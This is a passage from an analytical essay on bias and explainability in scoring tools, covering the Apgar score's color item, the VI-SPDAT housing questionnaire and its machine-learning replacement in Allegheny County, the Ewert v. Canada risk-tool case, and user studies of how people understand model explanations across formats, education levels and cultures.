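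Virginia Apgar, an American anesthesiologist, designed the score between 1949 and 1952 to compare methods of anesthesia (Jackson, 2025, *The Apgar score and race*). For example, babies delivered by cesarean section averaged 8.0 when the mother had a spinal anesthetic and 5.0 when she had a general one. Apgar considered color the least satisfactory of the five signs. Observers argued about it more than the others, a waxy coating hid the skin of most newborns, and pigmentation made blueness harder to judge. Jackson suggests that Apgar kept it because color lags behind breathing and heart rate. A blue baby with a strong pulse is probably recovering, while one with a weak pulse has probably been struggling for some time.

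The color item can change a baby's category only if the baby has lost points on other signs. A baby who gets full points for the other four signs has 8 points, which is normal, even with a zero for color.

The best evidence that the item is biased comes from a comparison with blood tests. Edwards, Wheatley and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between provider-assigned Apgar score and neonatal race*, studied 977 babies born at a Chicago hospital in 2019, of whom 553 were Black. Gases in umbilical cord blood show how well a baby was supplied with oxygen, without relying on anyone's judgment of the baby's color. The average acidity of this blood was almost the same for Black babies (a pH of 7.259) and others (7.256). Yet after the researchers adjusted for blood gases, length of pregnancy and complications, Black babies' odds of a higher color score one minute after birth were about half those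 of other babies (an odds ratio of 0.52). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

This comes close to a test of measurement invariance, since it compares babies in similar condition using a measure from outside the score. But the data come from one hospital, and cord blood reflects a baby's condition at delivery rather than a minute later. The researchers suggest that low scores may have led to unnecessary intensive care. Full-term Black babies had higher odds of admission (odds ratio 1.29), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.77, so there may be no difference.

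National records also show a gap at the top of the scale. Grünebaum, Bornstein and colleagues, in *Hidden in plain sight in the delivery room*, looked at American births from 2016 to 2019 and found that the odds of a perfect 10 were 0.47 times as high for babies with two Black parents as for white babies. They want to remove skin color from the score. The study compared all babies rather than equally healthy ones, so the gap could come from differences in scoring or in health. It also doesn't show that anyone received worse care, because scores of 9 and 10 fall in the same category.

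### What 6.8 million births show

*Associations between low Apgar scores and mortality by race* (Gillette, Boardman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the Apgar score predicts death equally well across groups. It used records of 6,809,653 American babies born in 2016 and 2017, all single births at full term with no major congenital abnormality. The table gives deaths in the first year per 1,000 babies. The odds ratio compares the odds of death for babies with low scores to those for babies in the same group with normal scores, adjusted for factors such as the mother's age, education and smoking.

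| Mother's group | Babies with a low score | Deaths after a low score | Deaths after a normal score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.25% | 79.3 | 1.4 | 54.4 |
| Hispanic | 0.19% | 87.7 | 1.2 | 70.0 |
| Black | 0.42% | 62.3 | 2.7 | 23.3 |
| Asian | 0.17% | 76.4 | 0.8 | 100.4 |
| Other | 0.33% | 78.8 | 2.7 | 26.8 |

A low score is a serious warning in every group, but Gillette and colleagues conclude that it is worse at identifying at-risk babies in the Black and "other" groups, where the odds ratios are smallest. They suggest that the color item may be part of the cause.

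The odds ratios are a poor guide to the color item, because they depend as much on the babies with normal scores as on those with low ones. In the "other" group, babies with low scores died almost exactly as often as white babies with low scores. The group's odds ratio is only half as large because its babies with normal scores died twice as often as white babies with normal scores. The Asian odds ratio is high because Asian babies with normal scores died less often. For Black babies, the death rates at both low and normal scores differ from the white rates. The death rate at low scores divided by the rate at normal scores is about 57 for white babies and 23 for Black babies. If Black babies with normal scores had died at the white rate, their ratio would have been about 45, so most of the gap comes from the higher death rate among Black babies with normal scores.

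More than four fifths of those deaths happened after the first four weeks. An examination five minutes after birth can't predict much about a baby's later housing, medical care or sleeping conditions. Gillette and colleagues also say social causes probably account for part of the pattern. *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality*, an earlier study of American births, found that Black babies with higher scores did worse than white babies only after the first four weeks. In the newer records, a small gap existed by then and grew much larger over the year.

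Deaths in the first week are a fairer test of the score. Among babies with low scores, 43.8 per 1,000 Black babies and 63.6 per 1,000 white babies died in that week. We would expect this difference if some Black babies received low scores when they were less ill, or if Black babies more often had a kind of trouble at birth that doctors can treat. Death rates can't distinguish these explanations, because a low score prompts doctors to help, and a baby they save looks like a false alarm in the data.

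The published counts also show that, of the babies who died in the first week, 51 percent of white babies and 45 percent of Black babies had a low score. Watching only babies with low scores would therefore miss a larger share of the Black babies who died. But 68 percent of the white babies and 66 percent of the Black babies had a score below 7, so a hospital that watches every baby below the normal range would miss about the same share of each group.

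### What the wider evidence says about color

*Systematic review of Apgar scores & cyanosis* (Fair, Furness and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies that compared white newborns with others or examined how staff learn to assess them. Seven concerned the Apgar score and three cyanosis. The three largest, including the one by Gillette and colleagues, covered 39 million births. All three found that low scores predict death in every ethnic group and that Black babies with low scores die less often than white ones. The review's abstract attributes the 39 million births to studies of child development, but those studies each had fewer than 400 children, and their results were inconsistent.

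Fair and colleagues think differences in scoring are the most likely reason for the better survival of Black babies with low scores. They cite research in which color was the only one of the five signs that differed by race. This is evidence that the color item is biased, but it doesn't show that the item accounts for the whole difference in survival.

In one study of cyanosis, observers judged the color of 93 babies while a laboratory measured the oxygen in their blood. The observers often saw blueness in babies with plenty of oxygen, but less often when the babies had dark skin. When they looked at the hands, they made this mistake with 18 percent of the dark-skinned babies who had plenty of oxygen, compared with 46 percent of all babies who did. If observers don't see too much blue in dark-skinned babies, the lower color scores in Chicago may come from the word "pink". A baby who is neither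 blue nor pink doesn't fit any of the three descriptions, so the scorer has to guess. The study had only 27 dark-skinned babies, so this explanation is only a possibility.

The tongue may be a better place to look. In another study, of 68 babies, its color indicated low oxygen as reliably in non-white babies as in white ones. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen by shining light through the skin, are more reliable than the eye but are also biased. In a study of 294 premature babies, they overestimated oxygen by an average of 1.73 percentage points in Black babies and 0.72 in white ones.

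### How clinicians actually use the score

Fair, Furness and colleagues (2024) interviewed 33 British health professionals and 24 parents for *Understanding stakeholder perspectives on Apgar score, cyanosis and identifying jaundice*. They found that many professionals did not follow the written rules, and many were shocked when the researchers showed them the official wording. Some automatically gave a 9 to any baby who was breathing well, and others filled in the score afterward. One explained, "We do say pink, but we just mean not blue." A midwife crossed out "pink" and wrote "well perfused", meaning that blood was reaching the tissues. Another professional thought "pink" was fine because it refers to the color of oxygenated blood rather than of skin.

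These habits may reduce the bias, since someone who reads "pink" as "not blue" has already corrected the item. They also weaken the main advantage of a scoring model, because the points explain the result only if someone has counted them. In an American study cited in the review, 90 percent of nurses scored a baby described on paper even though information for some signs was missing. Across European countries, the share of babies with a perfect 10 ranges from 9 to 93 percent, which is more likely to reflect local habits than the babies' health.

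Jackson argues that the wording is easy to fix, for example by writing "flushed" or "flesh-toned", and that people have done more harm by misusing the total score. Apgar meant the score to direct attention to babies who needed help and to compare groups of births, but others have treated it as a fact about an individual child's brain. One study, mostly of Black youths in Philadelphia, cited low scores combined with mothers' smoking as a cause of later crime. Jackson leaves open how often schools or courts have used scores against individual children.

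In 2023 the NHS Race and Health Observatory, which studies ethnic inequality in English health care, called for new ways to assess newborns from ethnic minorities. MSD Manuals' *Apgar Score*, a reference page for doctors, warns that skin color may be less useful for predicting outcomes in non-white newborns and recommends checking the lips and tongue.

The Apgar score is a clear case of the same condition showing different signs in different groups. There is good evidence that the color item is biased, but weak evidence that this bias has changed anyone's treatment.

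### The VI-SPDAT housing questionnaire

The closest real counterpart to the invented city's points sheet is the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. American homelessness agencies have to assess people in a standard way to receive federal money, and after its release in 2014 this became the most widely used tool for the purpose. An interviewer asks about 16 areas of a person's life, including health, drug use, legal trouble and daily activities. The version for single adults produces a total from 0 to 17:

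- 0 to 3 points: no housing help
- 4 to 7 points: rapid rehousing, which provides short-term help with rent
- 8 or more points: permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term home with services

Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019) report in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* that at least part of the questionnaire was developed from research on a mostly white, male and chronically homeless population. Nobody had validated it on a nationally representative sample. The researchers, from the consultancy C4 Innovations, analyzed the scores of 18,793 single adults in and around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke, Virginia.

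White people averaged 9.16 points and people of color 8.71. The difference is less than half a point, but it mattered at the cutoff of 8 points, which 63.4 percent of white people and 57.9 percent of people of color reached. Wilkey and colleagues describe people of color as "32% less likely" to get a high score, but this misreads an odds ratio. The odds of a high score for people of color were 0.76 times the odds for white people, so the odds were 32 percent higher for white people. Based on the percentages above, people of color were about 9 percent less likely to reach 8 points.

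The average for all people of color also combines groups with very different scores. Black people averaged 8.39 and Asian people 8.07, but Native Americans averaged 10.83, the highest of any group. Hispanic people scored slightly higher than non-Hispanic people, so any flaw in the questionnaire does not lower every minority's score. Among families, the kind of help recommended based on the score did not differ significantly by race.

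Race predicted the answers in 11 of the 16 areas. The table shows the odds that a single person of color scored a point in each of these areas, relative to a white person's odds.

| Area | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Drug or alcohol use | 0.62 |
| Mental health | 0.67 |
| Use of emergency services | 0.75 |
| Risk of harm | 0.77 |
| Risk of exploitation | 0.77 |
| Medications | 0.79 |
| Legal problems | 0.82 |
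| Managing money | 0.82 |
| Lack of meaningful daily activity | 1.11 |
| Trouble with self-care | 1.15 |
| Sleeping outdoors or in another place that is not a shelter | 1.25 |

White people were more likely to score points in eight areas of the questionnaire, and people of color in three. Wilkey and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire favors the vulnerabilities that white people report.

These figures don't prove that the items are biased, because the researchers did not compare people with equal needs. White homeless people may really have more of the listed problems. Black people made up 23 percent of Americans in poverty in 2018 but 40 percent of homeless Americans. If discrimination or a lack of family savings makes people homeless, those people may be healthier on average than people who lost their homes through illness or addiction. A lower average score would then be accurate.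 Whether the healthier group should wait longer for housing is a separate question about the program's purpose.

Another sign of unfairness that Wilkey and colleagues report is less convincing. Scoring a point in certain areas predicted a high total more strongly for white people than for people of color. For sleeping outdoors, for example, the odds ratios were 4.3 and 2.9. But a point adds one to anyone's total, so the difference must come from how problems cluster in each group, not from how the questionnaire is scored.

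The wording of the questions is stronger evidence. One item gives a point to people who are not taking medication that a doctor told them to take. Someone just as ill who has never been able to see a doctor truthfully answers no and doesn't get the point. The item misses this person's need because need looks different in people with poor access to health care, and no other part of the item covers treatment they never received. It also gives a point for selling medication, which is a strange sign of vulnerability and risky to admit.

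### Why people give answers that lower their score

Many of the questions are about illegal or embarrassing behavior, and a person has to say yes to gain a point. In interviews from Minnesota that Wilkey and colleagues cite, one assessor said that some questions "even seem incriminating". Another explained that housing programs used to turn away people with problems, so staff had advised clients to hide their problems. Under the new system, the same clients needed to reveal everything.

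An honest person may also fail to recognize a condition as an illness, or may not want to describe a relative as the cause of an eviction. Wilkey and colleagues suggest that people of color have more reason to distrust the interviewer, but the research on underreporting that they reviewed had not examined race directly. Another sign that the answers are unreliable is that, in a study they cite, scores correlated only very weakly with established measures of mental illness and addiction.

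People could answer more usefully if they knew how the points worked, but staff in Los Angeles had instructions not to reveal the score. An agency might reasonably fear that people would exaggerate if they knew which answers counted. Still, keeping the score secret leaves the people being scored without an explanation, even though the calculation is simple enough for anyone to check. A woman who hides her drug use out of fear can't learn that her answer lowered her score by a point, and she has no score to contest.

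### Replacing the questionnaire in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, stopped using the VI-SPDAT in 2020. Its replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, uses three machine-learning models instead of a readable score. The models use county records of health care, courts, child welfare and earlier homelessness, but not race. They predict whether a person will go to jail, enter a hospital for psychiatric care or make at least four emergency-room visits in the next year. The county combines the three predictions into a score from 1 to 10.

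*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) compares 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults from before and after the change. A person counts as "served" once a housing provider enrolls them, even if they never move into a home.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before | 7.5 | 8.4 |
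| Served, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Average new score, after | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Under the old system, Black and white clients with the same VI-SPDAT score were equally likely to be served. The gap in service between the two groups came at least partly from the scores, which fits the pattern in the other cities. Under the new system, the two groups had similar scores, with a slightly higher average for Black clients. Decisions also followed the new scores more closely. Yet the gap in service grew from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

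Much of the remaining gap came from people the new models could not assess well. If someone's county records were too recent, or they had not lived consistently in the county, staff used a short questionnaire made from the most predictive VI-SPDAT questions. They used it for 24.5 percent of white clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients, largely because Black clients had more complete records. The county then ranked each person by the higher of the two scores, so a second assessment could raise a client's score but not lower it.

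Among people who took this fallback questionnaire, 30.0 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients were served. Among everyone else, the published figures imply a gap of one or two percentage points, and Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference. The models treated the two groups similarly, but a rule about missing data gave white clients an extra chance about twice as often as Black clients.

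The fallback questionnaire may not explain the whole difference. Chronic homelessness and disability, which were more common among white clients, can also make a person eligible for particular programs. When the researchers adjusted for such factors, the racial difference among the 399 people who took the questionnaire was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate hardly shrank, and the sample is too small to settle the question.

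The study also doesn't rule out that the new score affected racial gaps. Before the change, among clients the new models would have placed at the highest risk, white clients were served more often than Black clients. That gap appeared to close afterward, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm this. The change also coincided with the pandemic, when the county altered its housing programs. The paper discloses that one of the researchers had led the development of the new tool.

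Scores that are similar across groups are not necessarily accurate. The new score and the VI-SPDAT correlated only weakly, at 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so they often disagreed about who was most at risk. The models count jail stays and hospital care because the county records them, so a person who suffers alone and avoids every public service may appear to be at low risk. By replacing the VI-SPDAT, the county reduced the racial difference in scores but gave up a score that applicants could, in principle, check by hand.

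### *Ewert v. Canada*

Jeffrey Ewert, who was serving life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, went to court to challenge five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Ewert is a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He argued that developers had built and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

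The tools differ in how much anyone can check:

- The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised has 20 items, such as superficial charm and lack of remorse. A trained assessor gives each item zero, one or two points after an interview and a review of the files.
- The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide has 12 items, including age at the time of the offense, alcohol problems and the score on the psychopathy checklist.
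- The Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide is a similar tool with 14 items, again including the psychopathy score.
- The Static-99 adds points for ten mostly factual items, such as age, earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger.
- The Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offender version combines fixed facts with assessors' ratings of things that treatment might change.

Only the Static-99 comes close to being a score sheet that a prisoner could check against the records. The others depend at least partly on clinical judgment. The two appraisal guides add up several numbers, one of which is a psychopathy score based on an assessor's opinion of someone's personality. An assessor who mistakes a quiet manner for a lack of feeling could raise that score, and therefore the total.

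Even factual items may mean different things in different groups. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide adds points if a person did not live with both biological parents until the age of 16. Many Indigenous people get these points because the state took them from their families and sent them to residential schools or foster care. The item may still predict violence among them, since such removals did lasting harm, but it may not indicate the same level of risk as it does among the men in an Ontario psychiatric hospital whose data researchers used to build the tool. Researchers would need data on Indigenous prisoners to find out.

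In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled partly in Ewert's favor. A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible, and the majority held that this duty covers the tools' results. The service had known about concerns over cultural bias for years but kept using the tools without doing the research needed to address them. Two judges dissented on this point because they read the statute as requiring the service to keep accurate records rather than to ensure that its tests are valid.

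The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. It found no proof that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment, and uncertainty about their accuracy was not enough to show that using them was arbitrary or discriminatory. The court declared that the service had broken the statute, but it did not ban the tools. It said that to keep using them, the service would have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and might have to stop depending on the results.

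The service lost because it had not checked whether the scores were biased, and the ruling didn't establish that they were. A city that used an untested housing sheet would be in a similar position if the law gave it a similar duty, even if a later study found the sheet fair.

A 2017 review for Canada's public safety department by Gutierrez, Helmus and Hanson found that the main risk tools generally predict reoffending among Indigenous people, but that several are less accurate for them than for others. Lower accuracy can have innocent causes; if most people in a group have long criminal records, for example, counting earlier convictions does less to distinguish between them. Whatever the cause, an individual score from a less accurate tool deserves less confidence.

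In 2022 Canada's Auditor General reported that the prison service placed Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security at twice the rate of other groups. Initial placements rely on another points tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which was not part of Ewert's case. As with the child protection tool in Queensland, unequal placement rates alone can't show whether the items are biased or the groups differ in risk.

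## Who understands the explanations

A score can measure every group equally well and still confuse some of the people it describes. To test Popoola and Sheppard's claim that rules, named concepts and readable models are more accessible, researchers would have to explain the same decisions in several formats to people from several backgrounds, then compare how much understanding differs between backgrounds in each format. Most experiments so far vary the format or record the readers' backgrounds, but not both.

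### Four different things to measure

Suppose the city sends refused applicants a points sheet and asks whether the decision seems fair. Applicants who say yes may have checked the total, misread it, or assumed that official letters are right. Trust is just as hard to interpret, since an applicant who understands a biased model has good reason to distrust it. Popoola and Sheppard add that groups with experience of discriminatory automation may reasonably distrust even accurate explanations.

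*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes a lending experiment that separately measures how understandable the explanation is, how fair the procedure is, how fair the information about it is, and how trustworthy the decision-maker is. None of these measures covers the ability to act on the explanation. An applicant may understand every line of a points sheet without realizing that a doctor's letter could change one of the ticks.

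### Six displays of the same loan decisions

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of anchors on ordinary readers. Its 438 participants, recruited online and mostly not experts in machine learning, each saw one of six displays for seven loan decisions. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it favored men. Two applicants differed only in sex, and the model approved only one of them.

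For each decision, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which fact mattered most, and which facts counted toward "yes" or "no". They also answered questions about bias and trust. The scores in the table are totals over the seven decisions, so they are useful only for comparing displays.

| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (bars for each fact's weight) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
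| SHAP waterfall (stacked arrows) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot (one divided bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (colored table of weights) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Graphs of what happens if one fact changes | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Anchors came last on understanding, but two of the three questions were about the weight or direction of each fact, and an anchor doesn't give either. The result is therefore limited evidence against the idea that rules are closest to human reasoning. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not suit the graphs, which weren't designed to show how important each fact is. The same objection applies to anchors. In the 2018 study of anchors, technically trained students predicted new decisions instead, and the rules helped them avoid wrong answers.

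A rule may show people when a result will repeat without teaching them much about what the model responds to. A refused applicant usually needs to know which fact to contest, and a list of weights may help more with that than a rule, even though it reads less like a reason.

People who saw anchors or the graphs were also the least likely to perceive bias. This may be because a rule that doesn't mention sex gives no hint that sex affects other decisions.

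Across all the displays, people who understood the model better trusted it slightly less, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers traced this to the bias they perceived in the model. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which multiplies out to a loss of about 0.63 points of trust for each point of understanding. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no significant link to trust.

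Follow-up experiments with another 380 people support this. When the researchers replaced the model with one that approved men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations while understanding hardly changed. In another experiment, they kept the biased model and changed only the display. People who saw extra graphs perceived less bias than people who saw a simpler version, and their trust was 0.20 standard deviations higher. A bank that picked the letter customers said they trusted most could therefore pick the one that best hid the model's bias.

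People also trusted the model much more when they thought it would lend to them, or when they agreed that it shouldn't. An applicant's distrust after a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the explanation was unclear. Self-rated understanding is not much better evidence, because its correlation with the test scores was only 0.33.

Participants varied in education, income and ethnicity, but Kaufman and colleagues don't report scores by any of these characteristics. They report that all 19 non-binary participants across the main study and the follow-ups considered the model discriminatory, whether they saw the biased version or the fairer one. The researchers suggest that a model with only two categories for sex may have made them feel excluded. If so, these participants objected to the categories themselves, and a clearer display would not have resolved their objection.

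### What Kaur and colleagues tested

Popoola and Sheppard give conflicting accounts of *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), mentioning readers' education in one place and non-experts in the other. The study tested neither rules nor people without experience of machine learning. Its participants were data scientists and others who worked with machine-learning models, and its survey excluded anyone who rated their own experience below 3 on a scale of 1 to 7. The planned comparisons were between two tools and between genuine and scrambled charts, not between levels of education.

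A survey of 197 people compared SHAP, a post hoc explanation tool, with an additive model, a readable model with a curve for each input. Those who used the additive model read the charts more accurately, felt more confident in their understanding and found the task less mentally demanding. This supports the claim that readable models are easier to understand than post hoc explanations. But the two groups saw different charts as well as different models, so chart design may explain part of the advantage. An additive model with many curves is also harder to check by hand than a five-item points sheet.

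People who could read the charts were still not critical enough. In an earlier part of the study, 11 data scientists worked with census data that contained deliberate faults. For example, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38. One participant noticed that being 38 had the largest positive influence on income, couldn't say why, and decided that it "makes sense". On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems built into the task, yet rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

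Some survey participants saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but few said they were suspicious of it. Across all versions of the survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model highly on readiness for use.

These results don't carry over directly to housing applicants. A data scientist had no way to know whether a stranger in the census was 38, but an applicant knows whether the entry "lives with relatives" is true. Applicants may therefore be better than professionals at finding errors in their own data, but worse at finding faults in how the model uses correct data.

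### How much people can take in

Kaur and colleagues also summarize two experiments on length. Lage and colleagues found that longer explanations overloaded people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could more easily work out what a model would predict when it used few inputs, but this did not change how willing they were to follow its predictions. Showing people the model's workings could even make them follow a wrong prediction, because they had too much information to deal with.

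This favors the short points sheet but is a problem for concept models, because a shortened list of concepts may not account for the result, as with the photograph of frying. A builder who wants a readable explanation therefore has to train the model to use fewer concepts. Neither experiment on length found a maximum that is safe for every reader. A caseworker who uses the same 20 concepts every day can probably handle more of them than an applicant who sees the list once.

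### Noticing that one person was treated unfairly

Different formats can also reveal different kinds of unfairness. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American crowd workers to judge predictions about whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- A row of pluses or minuses for each factor, showing how strongly it counted.
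- The percentage of people with each characteristic who had or hadn't reoffended.
- The changes to this defendant's details that would reverse the prediction.
- The outcomes of people with the same or similar details.

Half the participants saw predictions from a model that treated being African American as a sign of risk. The other half saw predictions from one trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to remove most of this effect. For some defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the prediction. Participants then rated the fairness of the software's method from 1 to 7.

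People gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. The drop was significantly larger when the explanation listed the changes that would reverse the result than when it showed pluses and minuses. The pluses and minuses resemble a points sheet, but they were the same for every defendant, so they showed that race counted but not that a particular defendant was close enough to the cutoff for race to decide the case. A points sheet can avoid this weakness by printing the person's total next to the cutoff. If a defendant has six points, one of them for race, and the cutoff is six, anyone can see that race decided the result.

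The ratings in Dodge and colleagues' study reflected people's values as well as what they had noticed. A third of participants thought it was fair to use race in such predictions or had no strong view. These participants did not give lower ratings when they learned that a defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white. Someone can fully understand an explanation without objecting to what it reveals, so the ratings don't measure who understood.

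The pattern involving views on race is also less certain than the main result. It appeared only after the researchers added participants' attitudes to the analysis, and each combination of model and explanation had about 20 people. The participants' own race had no significant effect on their ratings, but only about 34 participants were not white, or roughly four for each combination, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

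### Whether readers notice a flawed concept

A concept can rely on the wrong signs, as when every example of "socially isolated" describes someone who lives alone. If readers could see this from the examples, they could warn the city. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested something similar with photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. They showed the photographs to 59 people from a German university's volunteer pool, along with a simulated model's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. As an explanation, participants saw five other pictures that the model supposedly treated as similar.

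If all five pictures share a feature with the original, the model has probably used that feature. The researchers varied three features relevant to danger and one irrelevant feature, the background. Participants rated the model's performance from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
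| What the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants should have preferred varied backgrounds, because a model that relies on the background may fail somewhere else. An instruction video had explained why pictures that are too similar are a problem. Yet participants slightly favored identical backgrounds, though the difference was not significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 had no clear preference, 14 preferred identical backgrounds and only 5 preferred varied ones. When the distance from the tracks varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. The matching background, though irrelevant, seemed to make up for the mismatch in distance, which was important.

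Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question than what the model had learned. They may have checked only whether the pictures showed the things that make a situation dangerous. People do better when the flaw involves a single isolated feature. The paper cites earlier experiments in which concept explanations helped people detect a model's reliance on such a feature, for example a watermark on a medical image.

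An earlier study by Müller, which the paper summarizes, found that people also undervalued general concepts. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, some explanations used pictures of people doing various things on the tracks. Participants rated the model equally low for these explanations and for ones in which every picture showed the same wrong action.

This is a problem for anyone who wants concepts that work across cultures. A good set of examples of isolation would include a widow in a flat, a daughter-in-law in a house of nine and a student in a shared house. If readers respond as Müller's participants did, they may find this set less precise than fifty examples of people living alone. A city that chose its concepts by asking a panel which examples looked clearest might then choose the narrower set. People from large households might notice the problem more often, but neither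 study tested whether familiarity helps. Most applicants would see only the words "socially isolated", not the examples behind them.

### Does schooling make a difference?

Some of the best evidence on how education relates to understanding comes from a study of fairness rules rather than model explanations. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave each of 349 people one of four rules for fair hiring, written in everyday language and illustrated with pictures. The simplest rule required an employer to make offers to the same share of female applicants as male applicants. Participants then answered questions about what their rule allowed.

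The average score was 53 percent. After accounting for which rule they had read, people with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 23. Finishing high school without going further made no difference. People who read the hardest rule, which concerned qualified candidates who did not get offers, scored 11 points lower than people who read the simplest one, a gap almost as large as the one between the most and least educated groups.

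Plain language alone didn't make these rules equally accessible to everyone. The scores are somewhat rough, because the researchers dropped questions that didn't fit well with the others, leaving four to eight per rule. Including ethnicity did not improve the researchers' predictions of the scores. But about 72 percent of participants were white, and the analysis excluded people who didn't answer in English, so the study provides little evidence about people who would have found the language difficult.

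As in the loan experiment, people who understood more were more critical. Those with higher scores liked the rule less and agreed with it less, although both correlations were very weak, at 0.11. Self-rated understanding had no relationship with the scores. Saha and colleagues worry that the people who understand a rule least may also be the least likely to protest against it. A city that counts complaints could then wrongly conclude that these people are satisfied with the rule.

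None of this shows whether a simpler format helps people with less schooling more than it helps others. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2024 paper by Lünich and Keller as showing that an explanation's complexity and the reader's education combine to produce "dramatically different comprehension rates". If correct, this would support their argument, but they give no figures, and their account of Kaur and colleagues in the same passage is unreliable. The claim shouldn't carry much weight unless the original paper supports it.

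### Whose understanding researchers have studied

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for countries that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. About 12 percent of the world's people live in them. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies that asked people about explanations of AI decisions and were published between January 2012 and July 2022. Almost half (99) did not report their participants' country or region. Of the other 107 studies, 87 had participants only from WEIRD countries, 9 only from other countries, and 11 from both.

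Of these 107 studies, 75 stated conclusions about "users" or "people" in general, and 63 of those 75 had sampled only WEIRD countries. Studies with broader conclusions did not have significantly more diverse samples. In 193 of the full set of 206 studies, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect how people respond to explanations. Peters and Carman also examined 34 reviews of the field, and 28 of them didn't mention the possibility.

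A result from a narrow sample may still hold elsewhere. If longer explanations overload American readers, they may well overload readers in Kenya too. Peters and Carman therefore need a reason to expect differences, and they take one from research on how people explain behavior. In several studies, participants from individualist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as separate from others, mostly explained actions by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character. Participants from collectivist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as connected to others, more often referred to social roles, norms or circumstances. For example, someone from an individualist culture might say that a nurse helps a patient out of kindness, while someone from a collectivist culture might say that helping patients is a nurse's job.

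Peters and Carman argue that most explanations of AI resemble the first kind because they describe what happens inside the model, often in words such as "thinks" or "knows". They classified 183 of the 206 studies as testing such explanations. Only seven considered explanations that refer to things like social rules or context, and none compared how people respond to the two kinds.

One step in this argument is doubtful, because the psychological studies were about how people explain other people's behaviour, while a refusal letter explains what a model did with facts about the reader. A points sheet that deducts two points for living with relatives describes the inside of the model. It also attributes the lower score to the applicant's circumstances rather than their character, which is how collectivist participants tended to explain behaviour. In one of Peters and Carman's examples of an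 explanation for collectivist readers, the classifier gives a result because its rules assign that result to such cases. Points sheets and if-then rules already explain decisions this way, so by the paper's reasoning they might suit these readers better than a friendly letter about what the model "thinks".

Peters and Carman also list a finding that participants from East Asia preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did, which counts against a five-item sheet. In another, East Asian participants relied more on similarity when sorting objects into categories, so they might prefer to see similar past cases instead of a rule. These findings come from other tasks and don't show how an applicant would read a refusal.

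Critics have also questioned the contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures, and Peters and Carman report some of this criticism themselves. They cite Oyserman and colleagues to support the point that people within a country usually differ too much for national borders to separate cultures clearly. Many measures of culture derive from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, whose theory critics such as McSweeney have accused of overgeneralizing. Peters and Carman accept that the labels "individualist" and "collectivist" can stereotype people. They recommend asking participants separately about nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and relevant values, then checking which best predicts their responses. For the city, home language may matter more than any general style of thinking.

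*Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (Okolo, 2023) focuses on more practical obstacles, particularly in the Global South. Technical terms may need translating into local languages, internet connections may be poor, and people may have little experience with digital technology. In some places, several people commonly share one phone or other device, so a refusal that mentions mental illness or debt could reach everyone who uses it. An applicant might be afraid to open such a message or reply to it, even if they could understand it.

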